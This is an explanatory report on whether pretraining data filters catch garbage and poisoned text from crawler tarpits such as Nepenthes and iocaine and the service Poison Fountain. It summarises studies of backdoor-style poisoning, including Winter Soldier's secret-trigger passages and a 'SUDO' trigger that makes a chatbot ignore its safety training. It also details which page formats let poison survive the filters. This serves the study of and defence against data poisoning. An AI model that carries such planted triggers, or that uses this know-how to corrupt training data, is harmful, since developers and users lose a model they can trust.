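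The experiments also show that a filter that takes its standard from the data it is filtering can accept unwanted text if there is enough of it. Seo and colleagues added Chinese text to an English corpus. When the Chinese text amounted to 1% of the English text, the filter treated nearly all of it as noise, but with enough Chinese text, the filter began to accept it as normal. Garbage that made up a large share of a crawl could shift the median in the same way. A model trained on a fixed, clean collection such as Wikipedia avoids this problem.

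### Would perplexity have caught Winter Soldier's poisons?

A claim in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perplexity score means little without a comparison. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. They used optimisation to construct passages that teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training text. The method worked when these passages made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

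Bouaziz and colleagues then tested two defences against the poisoned passages. NVIDIA's quality classifier marked every passage as low quality. The passages had a perplexity of 8.6 ± 1.3, with a minimum of 6.2, under a model they call Llama 3.2 8B. (Meta's Llama 3.2 series has no 8B model, so this was probably Llama 3.1.) They conclude that either method would easily filter out the passages.

The published perplexity of 8.6 for the poisons doesn't show that a filter would catch them, because it comes without a score for clean text under the same model. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) offers the nearest comparison. Its one-billion-parameter models had a perplexity of 7.83 on unseen text from the Pile, a collection from 22 mostly curated sources, and 13.53 on Dolma, which is mostly web text. The comparison is rough because the models and tokeniser are different,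 but 8.6 looks like a normal score for ordinary text, and a limit low enough to remove the poisons might remove much of the clean data too.

A perplexity of 8.6 is also strangely low for this text. The printed sample includes "famous of Climate article discusses, fulfil to a better the way", which should be very hard to predict. The 8.6 may be the average negative log probability, which has to be exponentiated to give the perplexity. The perplexity would then be about 5,400, and the claim would be right. Scoring a few thousand clean pages with the same model would settle the question.

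The classifier result is clearer, but it also lacks a comparison, because Bouaziz and colleagues do not report how many clean pages the classifier would have marked as low quality.

### Good text with high scores

Perplexity is lower for text that resembles the model's training data. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022) trained KenLM on harmful web pages. Harmful pages then scored lower than harmless ones, so the filter removed pages below a threshold.

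A perplexity filter that uses Wikipedia as its standard may reject good writing in other styles. Wenzek and colleagues found valid text in the tail, including chatty blog comments and specialist forums with their own jargon. They decided not to delete anything by score because some of that text might be useful. Poems, program code and a museum's opening hours would probably score badly too.

Dialects are a particular problem for perplexity filters. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*, point out that Modern Standard Arabic is used in media and education but is nobody's native language. People speak regional dialects that differ from it in grammar and vocabulary. A model trained on formal Arabic would assign high perplexity to much of what Arabic speakers write to each other.

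Ankner and colleagues provide some evidence that perplexity filtering can weaken particular abilities. They scored two datasets with a small model, kept half of each and trained larger models on what remained. Average performance improved, but symbolic problem solving got worse in all four comparisons. In the largest drop, a three-billion-parameter model's score fell from 4.88 to 2.91, where zero is equivalent to guessing.

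### Are the most predictable pages the best?

Later experiments by Marion and colleagues found that pages of middling perplexity produced the best models, whereas CCNet's results suggest that lower perplexity is better. They trained models on the lowest, middle or highest part of a Common Crawl sample, ranked by perplexity. The lowest-perplexity pages gave the worst results, and these got even worse when a larger model did the scoring. Keeping only the middle half improved predictions on unseen web text by 0.97% compared with using everything.

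Ankner and colleagues got the best results from the middle half of Dolma by perplexity, but from the highest-perplexity half of the Pile. The difference from CCNet may be due to the starting material. Marion and colleagues used a crawl sample already cleaned by rule-based filters, which had probably removed much of the high-perplexity junk. The Pile is mostly curated, so its high-perplexity pages are more likely to be specialist text than noise.

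Keeping the half of an attacked crawl with the highest perplexity would be a bad choice, because it would retain every page of random characters and shuffled words that earlier steps had missed. Keeping the middle half is safer because it excludes both noise and endless repetition, but it also discards half the data and would still retain copied pages, templates and Poison Fountain's prose.

### Few recent pipelines use it

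Zhang and colleagues describe perplexity filtering as a step that published pipelines omit. FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline do not use it. *K2-V2* (2025) lists the steps used to produce TxT360's web text, from extraction to global deduplication. The quality filters in that list are repetition removal, document rules and line correction.

*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) names Dolma as an example of perplexity filtering, but according to Dolma's own description, its quality filtering of web pages uses rules taken from Gopher and C4.

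Older perplexity filters still affect new datasets indirectly. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a corpus for South African languages that draws partly on CulturaX, a multilingual dataset whose builders used KenLM scores in cleaning. This may be a weak safeguard for small languages, because a model needs plenty of clean text before its scores are reliable, and the Wikipedias in those languages are often tiny.

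Developers who want a learned score now mostly use classifiers trained on examples of good pages. These may not always be better than perplexity filters, since *Rethinking KenLM* reports that KenLM outperformed a fastText classifier trained on the same data.

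## Can a learned quality classifier tell garbage from good text?

To build a quality classifier, developers collect text they consider good, pair it with ordinary web pages, and train a small model to tell the two groups apart. The model scores every page in the crawl, and the developers keep the pages with the highest scores. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that this filtering removed 90% of the data for both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

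*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind DCLM-Baseline, compared this approach with others by filtering one pool of web text in different ways and training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each filtered set. The scores are average accuracies on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

| Filter added to RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication | Score |
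|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Top fifth of pages by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Semantic deduplication | 27.1 |
| Asking a seven-billion-parameter chat model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity under a small neural model | 29.0 |
| fastText quality classifier | 30.2 |

The classifier outperformed the perplexity filter, the opposite of what *Rethinking KenLM* found, perhaps because the two models in this comparison were trained on different examples. The perplexity model was trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and the classifier on questions and answers.

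### DCLM: pages that read like an answer

Li and colleagues trained DCLM's classifier on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers for training chatbots, and ELI5 ("explain like I'm five"), a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. They kept only ELI5 questions whose top-scoring answer had a score of at least five, and paired each with that answer. The negative examples were random web pages that had passed RefinedWeb's filters.

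The score depends heavily on the choice of good examples. With seven-billion-parameter models, this classifier raised the score from 38.3 to 41.0. When Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the good examples, the score was 35.7, worse than with no classifier.

The classifier is a fastText model, like those that identify languages, but its features are whole words and pairs of neighbouring words. It gives each page a probability of belonging with the good examples. DCLM-Baseline keeps the 10% of pages with the highest probabilities. Keeping the top 20% instead lowered the benchmark score of a language model trained on the pages from 41.0 to 38.7.

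The classifier's probability is useful only for ranking pages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes using the same classifier to select web text for a later stage of training, with a cut-off of 0.033, so a page could pass with a calculated 3.3% chance of being good. About 65.6% of the text passed.

### FineWeb-Edu: marks for classroom use

The first step in building FineWeb-Edu was to have a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The prompt adds points one at a time, the first for some basic information on educational topics, even among adverts. A page can get a second point despite an "incoherent writing style". The third requires coherent text that introduces ideas from the school curriculum, and a page with four points could be a textbook chapter.

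Rating every page this way would cost too much, so the builders trained a small model to predict the ratings. An existing model with 110 million parameters turns each page into an embedding, and a linear regression turns the embedding into a score. They trained only the regression, using 410,000 of the rated pages. They round each score to a whole number and keep pages with at least 3, so a score of about 2.5 is enough. On the remaining 50,000 rated pages, the model's decisions at this cut-off agreed with Llama's ratings with an F1 score of 82%.

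### Several classifiers, or a separate cut for each topic

Losing 90% of the data is a problem for developers who want to train on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Su and colleagues at NVIDIA therefore combined several classifiers, two of which use FineWeb-Edu's design with ratings from other language models. The resulting dataset has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion of synthetic text. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* reports that the dataset has four times as many unique real tokens as DCLM, and that an eight-billion-parameter model trained on it does as well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, as one trained on DCLM.

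An ensemble meant to recover good pages has to keep some that only one of its classifiers rates highly, so garbage can pass when a single classifier misjudges it. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead kept only pages selected by several classifiers, and report in *Ultra-FineWeb* that this consistently improved their models. Requiring agreement is also safer against garbage, provided the classifiers don't all misjudge the same pages.

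*Olmo 3* describes a pipeline for Dolma 3 that drops or repeats text on a sliding scale of quality. A fastText model first sorts pages into 24 topics, so a recipe is compared mostly with other recipes rather than with physics lessons. Within each topic, the pipeline drops the lowest-quality 40% of text and repeats the best text up to seven times.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same framework with twenty quality levels. According to the report, the classifier then has to rank pages reliably across the whole range of scores. Mistakes also do more harm, because a garbage page that reaches the top level could count seven times.

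### What it costs to score the web

Wang and colleagues give 6,000 hours on a single H100 graphics processor for scoring 15 trillion tokens with a FineWeb-Edu-style classifier, and 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors for doing the same with fastText. Because the hardware differs, the two figures are not directly comparable. The last two rows of the table are calculations from these figures.

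| | FineWeb-Edu style | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 6,000 GPU-hours | 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs |
| Duration | 4 days on 64 GPUs | 4 days on ten such machines |
| Cost at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour and $0.04 per CPU-hour | $12,000 | $3,200 |

Either amount is small compared with what it takes to train a large model. By Wang and colleagues' figures, 6,000 GPU-hours would train five one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each.

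The difference in speed can matter more to a small team. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), about a Turkish language model, describes a classifier that handled 96.5 documents per second. Its builders trained a fastText model on that classifier's decisions. The fastText model handled 8,880 documents per second and agreed with the classifier on 94.4% of new documents. At those speeds, the classifier would take 240 days to process a Common Crawl snapshot of two billion pages, and the fastText model would take 2.6 days.

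### Word pairs without sentences

fastText averages its features, so it makes no difference where on the page a phrase occurs. The museum sentence has 12 words and 11 pairs of neighbours. The shuffled version keeps all the words but none of the pairs.

DCLM's classifier scores text using its individual words and word pairs. Markov text contains both at roughly the same rates as its source, so the classifier should give the two about the same score. Ultra-FineWeb's classifier also uses sequences of three tokens, but a generator that chooses each word based on the previous two would mostly reproduce those as well.

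Word order also does little to help the classifier do its intended job. When Li and colleagues left out the word pairs, the score fell only from 41.0 to 40.0, and on a larger set of 53 tasks it rose from 21.4 to 22.1. A builder who looks only at benchmark scores therefore has little reason to make the classifier better at recognising scrambled sentences.

Shuffling might even raise a poor page's score. Suppose the words and pairs in a passage have an average weight of −4, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. If shuffling replaces all the pairs with new ones that count as neutral, the average for a passage as long as the museum sentence rises to −2.1 and the probability to 11%, well above OLMo 2's cut-off. But fastText stores pairs in a limited number of shared slots, so new pairs aren't exactly neutral, and the score could rise less or fall.

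### Only the first 512 tokens

FineWeb-Edu's classifier can detect word order because its embedding model is a small transformer. But that model was built for search, where the subject of a page matters more than whether its sentences make sense together, and the classifier's regression can only use what the embedding contains. The classifier's training pages also came from FineWeb, whose filters had already removed much of the web's nonsense, so it had few examples of nonsense to learn from.

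Length is a more definite limit, because the embedding model accepts at most 512 tokens. Li and colleagues measured an average of 1,179 tokens per page with the extractor that FineWeb uses. If a pipeline scores only the beginning of a page that long, more than half of the text doesn't affect the score. Garbage below a good opening would then pass, and so would junk comments under a long article. Scoring long pages in several parts would fix this but take more computing time.

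### The seven kinds of garbage

The following table gives expected scores for English classifiers. They follow from the designs described above, and nobody measured them on these examples.

| Kind | DCLM-style fastText | FineWeb-Edu style |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Same as the original | Same as the original |
| Template pages | Close to the original | Close to the original |
| Random characters | Largely accidental | Low |
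| Shuffled real words | Depends mainly on vocabulary | Probably low |
| Markov text | Close to the source text | Below the source text, by an unknown amount |
| Wrong language or script | Largely accidental | Probably low |
| Keyword and link spam | Probably low | Low |

A quality classifier scores a copied page entirely on its text, so every copy gets the same score. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about travel and business. Its classifier would probably reject ten thousand copies of a museum's opening hours, but it would accept ten thousand copies of a good physics lesson.

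fastText gives pages of random characters an arbitrary score because it has no vectors for words that never occurred in training. Language identification usually removes such pages earlier. Emami Gohari and colleagues also filter out pages that a tokeniser splits into unusually many or few tokens, which should catch random letters.

A learned classifier should have its clearest advantage over text rules on keyword spam written in complete sentences. *MoganBert-TR* added a classifier because its rules did not remove grammatical but worthless text, such as gambling pages, adverts and articles written for search engines. Its first attempt also removed legitimate short texts.

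For scrambled text, the classifier result from Winter Soldier is too inconclusive to settle the matter.

### Why removing nine tenths may change nothing

A classifier that keeps 10% of the good pages and 10% of the garbage does not change garbage's share of the training text. The table is based on the assumptions that garbage makes up 1% of the pages before filtering and that the filter keeps 10% of the good pages.

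| Garbage pages that pass | Share of garbage afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 2.9% |

Markov text made from clear explanations could therefore make up a larger share of the dataset after DCLM's classifier than before it.

A percentile cut, like CCNet's thirds, depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose every garbage page scores lower than every genuine one. DCLM's cut keeps 10% of all pages, so if half the pool is garbage, 20% of the genuine pages pass instead of 10%. In Li and colleagues' tests, loosening the cut that much lowered the trained model's score by 2.3 points. If only 1% of the pool is garbage, 10.1% of the genuine pages pass, which is a negligible change.

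Filtering by topic is easier to overwhelm. Dolma 3 keeps 60% of each topic, so once garbage makes up more than 40% of a topic, some of it passes even if the classifier ranks all of it last. For a topic that holds one twenty-fourth of the pool's genuine text, garbage equal to about 2.8% of all the genuine text in the pool would reach that limit if it were all sorted into that topic. FineWeb-Edu and Ultra-FineWeb avoid this problem by using a fixed score cut-off, which for Ultra-FineWeb is a probability of 0.5.

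### A tea review in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much a page's style affects its classifier score. They had the 72-billion-parameter language model Qwen 2.5 rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. Then they scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from Nemotron-CC, all built on the same embedding model.

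| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that pass only when rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results give that figure for the Mixtral-based classifier and 6% for FineWeb-Edu.)

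Six percent is a lot for a filter this strict, since FineWeb-Edu normally keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. For example, a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it originally scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which includes the phrase "a user recently prepared a cup of tea", scored 2.76, which rounds to 3 and passes. A post inviting readers to reply with their own haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a lesson on binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed.

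Some of the increase follows from the rating prompt, which includes coherence and consistency among its criteria for a higher score. The rewriting model also didn't always follow its instructions. It ended the binary lesson with a new sentence recommending the material to teachers, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that such errors make their percentages approximate. Even so, changing the tone of a tea review doesn't make it more useful in a classroom. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

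They traced part of the problem to the ratings that such classifiers learn from. Three master's students each rated 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's prompt, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. This figure doesn't apply to typical pages, because the researchers chose pages whose scores changed most in the rewriting. It also doesn't show that human ratings would select better training data, and Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for this.

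The experiment shows that changing a page's style alone can lift its score over the cut-off, and Markov text made from encyclopaedia articles would keep some of their style. But all the rewritten pages still made sense, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifiers would score meaningless text. Under FineWeb-Edu's prompt, incoherent text on an educational topic should get at most two points. The small classifier only approximates those ratings, and a two-point page passes if the classifier overrates it by half a point.

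### What the score really measures

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what classifiers like DCLM's select. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of good examples and web pages would give page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page among the good examples and on the web. Suppose physics lessons make up 0.1% of the good examples and 0.01% of the web, while film reviews make up 1% and 2%. Lessons score 0.91 and reviews 0.33, although reviews are ten times as common as lessons among the good examples. The score therefore depends as much on how rare a kind of page is on the web as on how common it is among the good examples.

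Their experiments support this. They trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top fractions of a web dataset. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but for most sets of good examples, the models eventually got worse at predicting the good examples. For two of the sets, models trained on strictly filtered text predicted those examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. In another test, they filtered the web to build a large good collection and trained a second classifier on it. A model trained on the top 1% of text as ranked by that classifier reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained directly on the good collection.

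They conclude that such filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, but the bad text in question is the kind already common on the web. Markov text is rare both there and among the good examples, so the formula divides one very small number by another, and the training data hardly determines the result. The classifier therefore has to rely on features that Markov text shares with ordinary text, such as vocabulary.

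Nait Saada and colleagues also worked with shuffled text, but only as training data. Models trained on mixtures with less shuffling mostly did better even on heavily shuffled text, except when their training data contained no shuffled text. Datasets selected by classifier score showed no such pattern, and the researchers suggest that the score reflects style and subject more than general quality. They did not test whether a classifier would reject the shuffled pages.

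The filters are still useful to developers. With better training settings, DCLM's classifier raised the MMLU score of Li and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model from 25.5%, about the level of guessing, to 38.3%. FineWeb-Edu raised the score on the same test from 33% to 37%, with a smaller model and an easier scoring method. But Wang and colleagues found that after training on 380 billion tokens, plain FineWeb gave better results than FineWeb-Edu on several tests of common sense.

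### Adding garbage to the training examples

The most direct remedy is to include garbage among the negative examples. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes a classifier trained partly on artificial bad text. It sorts text into high, medium and low quality using 200 features. On unseen validation data, it achieved an F1 score of 0.97 for both high and low quality, but it recognised only 51% of the medium texts. If the validation data contained the same types of artificial damage as the training data, these figures are weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle a new type.

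DCLM's method could adapt to new garbage without anyone designing examples, because its negatives are random web pages. If 1% of those pages were garbage, a new training run would include about 2,000 garbage pages labelled as bad. This works only if developers retrain the classifier on recent pages, and the OLMo 2 team used DCLM's published one. Retraining also can't overcome the limits of fastText's features. A fastText model can learn to reject the vocabulary of *Ulysses*, but to reject Markov text generated from ordinary news articles, it would have to reject the articles too.

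## What happened when the output of real tarpits and poisoning services was put through real pipelines?

Most conclusions so far about the seven kinds of garbage are inferred from published thresholds and the design of each filter. Zhang and colleagues tested many of the same filters on real output from the tarpits Nepenthes and iocaine and the poisoning service Poison Fountain. They also searched Common Crawl and FineWeb for pages that such tools had already served.

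### How the test worked

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain's live service, 98% of them unique. They sorted these into 968 pieces of text and 1,003 of code, leaving out 29 that were mixed or unreadable. They ran iocaine on their own machine and sampled 2,000 of its pages. They used Nepenthes's original Markov generator and page templates to make 2,000 pages from public-domain books and another 2,000 from web text.

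The web samples used for comparison were 1,904 unfiltered responses from six Common Crawl snapshots of 2026 and 2,000 documents from the finished FineWeb dataset. The code samples were 2,000 files from 104 GitHub repositories and 2,000 from The Stack, a curated collection of openly licensed source code.

They applied individual filters to each sample, then reproduced four complete pipelines: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline for text, and StarCoder2 for code. Each reproduction had its own thresholds and order of steps, and the three text pipelines had their own text extractors. All four included deduplication, but each sample had only about 2,000 pages, so there were far fewer copies to find than in a real crawl.

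### Survival in the text pipelines

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Poison Fountain, text only | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Finished FineWeb documents | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

FineWeb's own documents had already passed FineWeb's pipeline once, so the loss of 15% of them suggests that the reproduction isn't exact.

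The next table gives the share of pages that single steps accepted. The language identification figures come from the DCLM-Baseline pipeline.

| Step | Iocaine | Nepenthes | Poison Fountain text | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 6.1% | 99.6% | | 24.3% of the unfiltered crawl |
| Gopher's quality rules | 36.3% | Almost all | | 98.3% of real web text |
| DCLM's quality classifier | 89.7% | | 42.6% | 11.2% of English pages in the unfiltered crawl |

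FineWeb's extractor found no main text on 1,999 of the 2,000 iocaine pages because they have no article body, so those 1,999 never reached the quality filters. DCLM-Baseline's extractor keeps link text, but language identification removed most of the pages and Gopher's rules removed the rest. Without those steps, the pipeline's quality classifier, which looks only at words and word pairs, would have kept nine in ten of the iocaine pages.

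Nepenthes pages got further because the generator imitates real prose. According to Zhang and colleagues, a different step stopped most of them in each pipeline: FineWeb's own three-rule filter, C4's rule on final punctuation, and DCLM-Baseline's learned classifier. The perplexity filter that let through only about 1% of Nepenthes text is in none of these pipelines.

Poison Fountain's text mostly looks like technical documentation, and this format determined whether filters kept it. Gopher's requirement that 80% of words contain a letter accounted for 97.2% of all removals. C4 doesn't have that rule and kept half the text. FineWeb kept 1.6% of Poison Fountain's documentation-style pages and only 0.3% of genuine documentation pages.

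The filters didn't pick out the false text either. Researchers checked 158 Poison Fountain texts by hand and found errors in 69.6% of them. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of these texts, of which 23 (85.2%) contained errors. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the share of texts with errors, but there is no sign that it lowered it. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, slightly above FineWeb's 1.14.

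### Does filtering reduce the share of garbage?

Nepenthes looks well filtered compared with ordinary English pages. Zhang and colleagues found that 33.2% of the unfiltered pages that passed language identification survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. The highest survival rate for Nepenthes was 6.7% in FineWeb and 3.6% in C4, so an English page was about five times as likely to survive FineWeb and 13 times as likely to survive C4.

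But most of a crawl isn't English, and an English dataset drops all of those pages too. If Nepenthes text made up 1% of crawled pages, it would still make up about 0.8% of the pages left after FineWeb's filters and 0.2% after C4's. Poison Fountain's text would rise from 1% to about 1.5% in FineWeb and 3.2% in C4. These shares are calculated from the survival rates in the table and are probably too low, because the ordinary pages came from 1,865 different hosts, so deduplication probably removed far fewer of them than it would in a full crawl.

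DCLM-Baseline kept 2.0% of the Nepenthes pages, compared with 0.2% of the unfiltered crawl. Zhang and colleagues explain that the Markov pages are all in English and then pass the classifier at about the same rate as ordinary pages. That fits the classifier's design. The exact ratio is unreliable because the 0.2% represents only about four of 1,904 pages.

### From 16.4% to 91.9% with a full stop

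The highest survival rate for any tarpit text came from tests based on a third tarpit, not from Nepenthes or iocaine. Zhang and colleagues had found this tarpit in Common Crawl, on the website of the blogger who built it. The researchers copied its page format, filled it with Markov text trained on Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, and then changed one property of the format at a time.

| Page format | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
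|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt as found | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the end of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Stop words removed | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| 60 links per page instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

Without final punctuation, 16.4% of the pages survived FineWeb. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised that to 91.9%, although the text made no more sense. The difference very probably comes from FineWeb's own requirement that more than 12% of lines end in punctuation. Zhang and colleagues don't name the rule for this test, but FineWeb leaves out C4's stricter punctuation rule, and its own quality filter also stopped Nepenthes. The 16.4% survival rate is odd, because a page with no final punctuation should always fail the 12% rule. Perhaps some paragraphs still ended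 in a question mark or a closing quotation mark.

Both rates include FineWeb's last step, deduplication, which had little to remove because the generator wrote new text for every page.

The blogger's original tarpit, by contrast, served a small stock of pages under many addresses, in one case the same page under 13. Common Crawl had captured it 179 times but stored only 55 distinct documents. All 55 passed every text rule in FineWeb, but near-duplicate removal eliminated 17 of them. The remaining 38 were 69.1% of the distinct documents and about 21% of all captures.

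The results for C4 and DCLM-Baseline depend more on the choice of source text than FineWeb's does. C4 rejected about half the rebuilt pages because they contained words from Darwin's discussion of sexual selection that are on C4's list of obscenities. DCLM's classifier rejected all the rebuilt pages, but it let through a few pages with shorter paragraphs and some of the Nepenthes pages made from other sources. When Zhang and colleagues used modern web text instead of Darwin, 96.7% of the pages still survived FineWeb.

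At a survival rate of 91.9%, garbage that made up 1% of crawled pages would make up almost 10% of the pages FineWeb keeps. The low rates for Nepenthes are therefore weak evidence that FineWeb can keep out Markov text in general. The two tarpits produce the same kind of nonsense, but FineWeb's results differ because the tarpits lay out the text differently.

### Defective code passes as easily as ordinary code

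Poison Fountain also serves program code, and the filters removed almost none of it. Three members of the research team checked 164 code samples by hand and found at least one defect in 109 of them, or 66.5%. They looked for calls to nonexistent functions, misuse of real ones, false statements of fact, and broken logic. In a wider audit that also included the 158 texts, the three agreed closely, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

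The pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. Zhang and colleagues report these survival rates:

| Code | Survived StarCoder2's pipeline |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered GitHub files | 95.0% |
| The Stack | 95.3% |

Of the hand-checked samples that survived filtering, 65.2% had defects, almost the same share as before, so this pipeline can't separate the defective samples from the others. The figures don't show how much worse Poison Fountain's code is than ordinary code, which also has bugs, because the team did not check ordinary code in the same way.

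One of the printed samples tests whether a value is present, but the code for the two possible answers is swapped, so a present value is written as missing and a missing one is encoded as if it were present. The swapped version has the same line lengths, vocabulary and syntax as the correct one, so any filter that accepts the correct version for its form will also accept the swapped one. Rejecting the swapped version requires some knowledge of what the program is meant to do.

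Simple content checks didn't work well either. Testing whether the libraries a program imports exist would remove a larger share of genuine code than of poisoned code, because 10.0% of The Stack had imports that couldn't be resolved, compared with only 3.0% of Poison Fountain's code. Among Python files that use the standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's and 3.8% of The Stack's referred to something that isn't in it. Zhang and colleagues also built a detector that compared names in code with a list of known ones, but it flagged 61.5% of genuine names as invented.

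Six language models were given the same criteria as the human checkers. The best model's agreement with the checkers was 0.57. Three models got the overall defect rate roughly right but flagged different documents. The models had most trouble with broken logic and misused functions, which a reader can often recognise only from the whole document.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers verify imports, program behaviour and factual claims. Judging by their own figures, checking imports would achieve little here. Running programs against tests would be more informative, but many files on GitHub can't run on their own, and most lack a description precise enough to test against.

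### Poison that is known to work

Poison Fountain's effect on models is unproven, so Zhang and colleagues also tested documents from three published attacks that had changed a model's behaviour. One planted a trigger word in film reviews, and another, TrojanPuzzle, targeted code-completion models. The third used the trigger "SUDO" to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. The researchers also put the clean version of each poisoned document through the same filters.

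The survival rates of poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Poisoned versions sometimes survived more often, because the poisoning lengthened short documents or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers, which helped them pass Gopher's rules.

This comparison is less relevant to web crawls than the tests of tarpit output. The SUDO attack was designed for preference data, which developers use after pretraining to teach a chatbot which answers people like. Such data would not normally pass through FineWeb's filters. But the result is consistent with the code test, since these filters do not check for what makes a document harmful.

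### What had already reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

To find tool output on the public web, Zhang and colleagues collected 173 candidate addresses from Reddit and narrowed them to eight that people had described as serving generated content. They downloaded and checked every archived page from these eight, and found tool output from three of them in the six crawls from January to June 2026.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
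|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| Blogger's Markov tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The other five had none, for various reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another built its pages in the browser, so the archive saved them without their content.

Iocaine is missing from the table because nobody on Reddit had named the two sites its developer runs. Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct documents of tool output from them, far more than from the other three together. These numbers are still tiny compared with the size of the crawls. If each of the six crawls was as large as August 2026's, they held about 13 billion pages in total, and the 704 captures amount to one page in 18 million.

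The archived pages passed the filters at rates similar to the laboratory samples. For the Nepenthes maze, the rates were 3.0% in FineWeb, 6.1% in C4 and 5.9% in DCLM-Baseline. All ten archived Poison Fountain code files passed StarCoder2's pipeline.

The page in FineWeb about the Red Sox and Las Vegas comes from the same Nepenthes maze. Common Crawl captured 53 of the maze's pages across four crawls in 2025, early enough for FineWeb to include them. Zhang and colleagues searched the FineWeb documents from two of those crawls, more than 443 million in all. The two crawls held 36 of the maze's pages, one of which was in FineWeb, with a timestamp that matches the Common Crawl capture to the second. The reproduced pipeline's survival rate of 3.0% predicts 1.1 pages out of 36, which is close to the real result, although a single page is a weak test.

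Poison Fountain's output would be much harder to find on unknown websites. Every response is new, so each error the researchers confirmed occurred only once in the 2,000 responses they collected. Searching the web for a known error would therefore find nothing. Searching for the phrases that do recur would return plenty of genuine pages, because those phrases are ordinary names and licence texts.

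### Do tarpits harm models?

Toolmakers and their supporters expect these tools to do damage. PC Gamer reports that the Nepenthes website invites people to let crawlers swallow as much nonsense as they can store "and choke on it". The United Nations University has repeated the claim that tarpits can degrade training data and might lead to model collapse, a severe loss of quality usually associated with training on machine-generated text. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, describes a tool with a more modest aim, which is to make scraped text less useful in the hope that scraping will no longer be worthwhile.

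Sceptics think filters or the size of the web will make the garbage harmless. Xe Iaso compares poisoning training data to peeing in the sea, according to heise online's *Like peeing in the sea*. Frederick Jahn of Centennal told Digiday that the method was "like a gimmick". Both have a commercial interest, since Iaso's company sells a different kind of protection and Jahn builds AI products. Simon Wistow of Fastly, who defends the method, also has a commercial interest. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) leaves open whether AI companies could easily sift the poison out.

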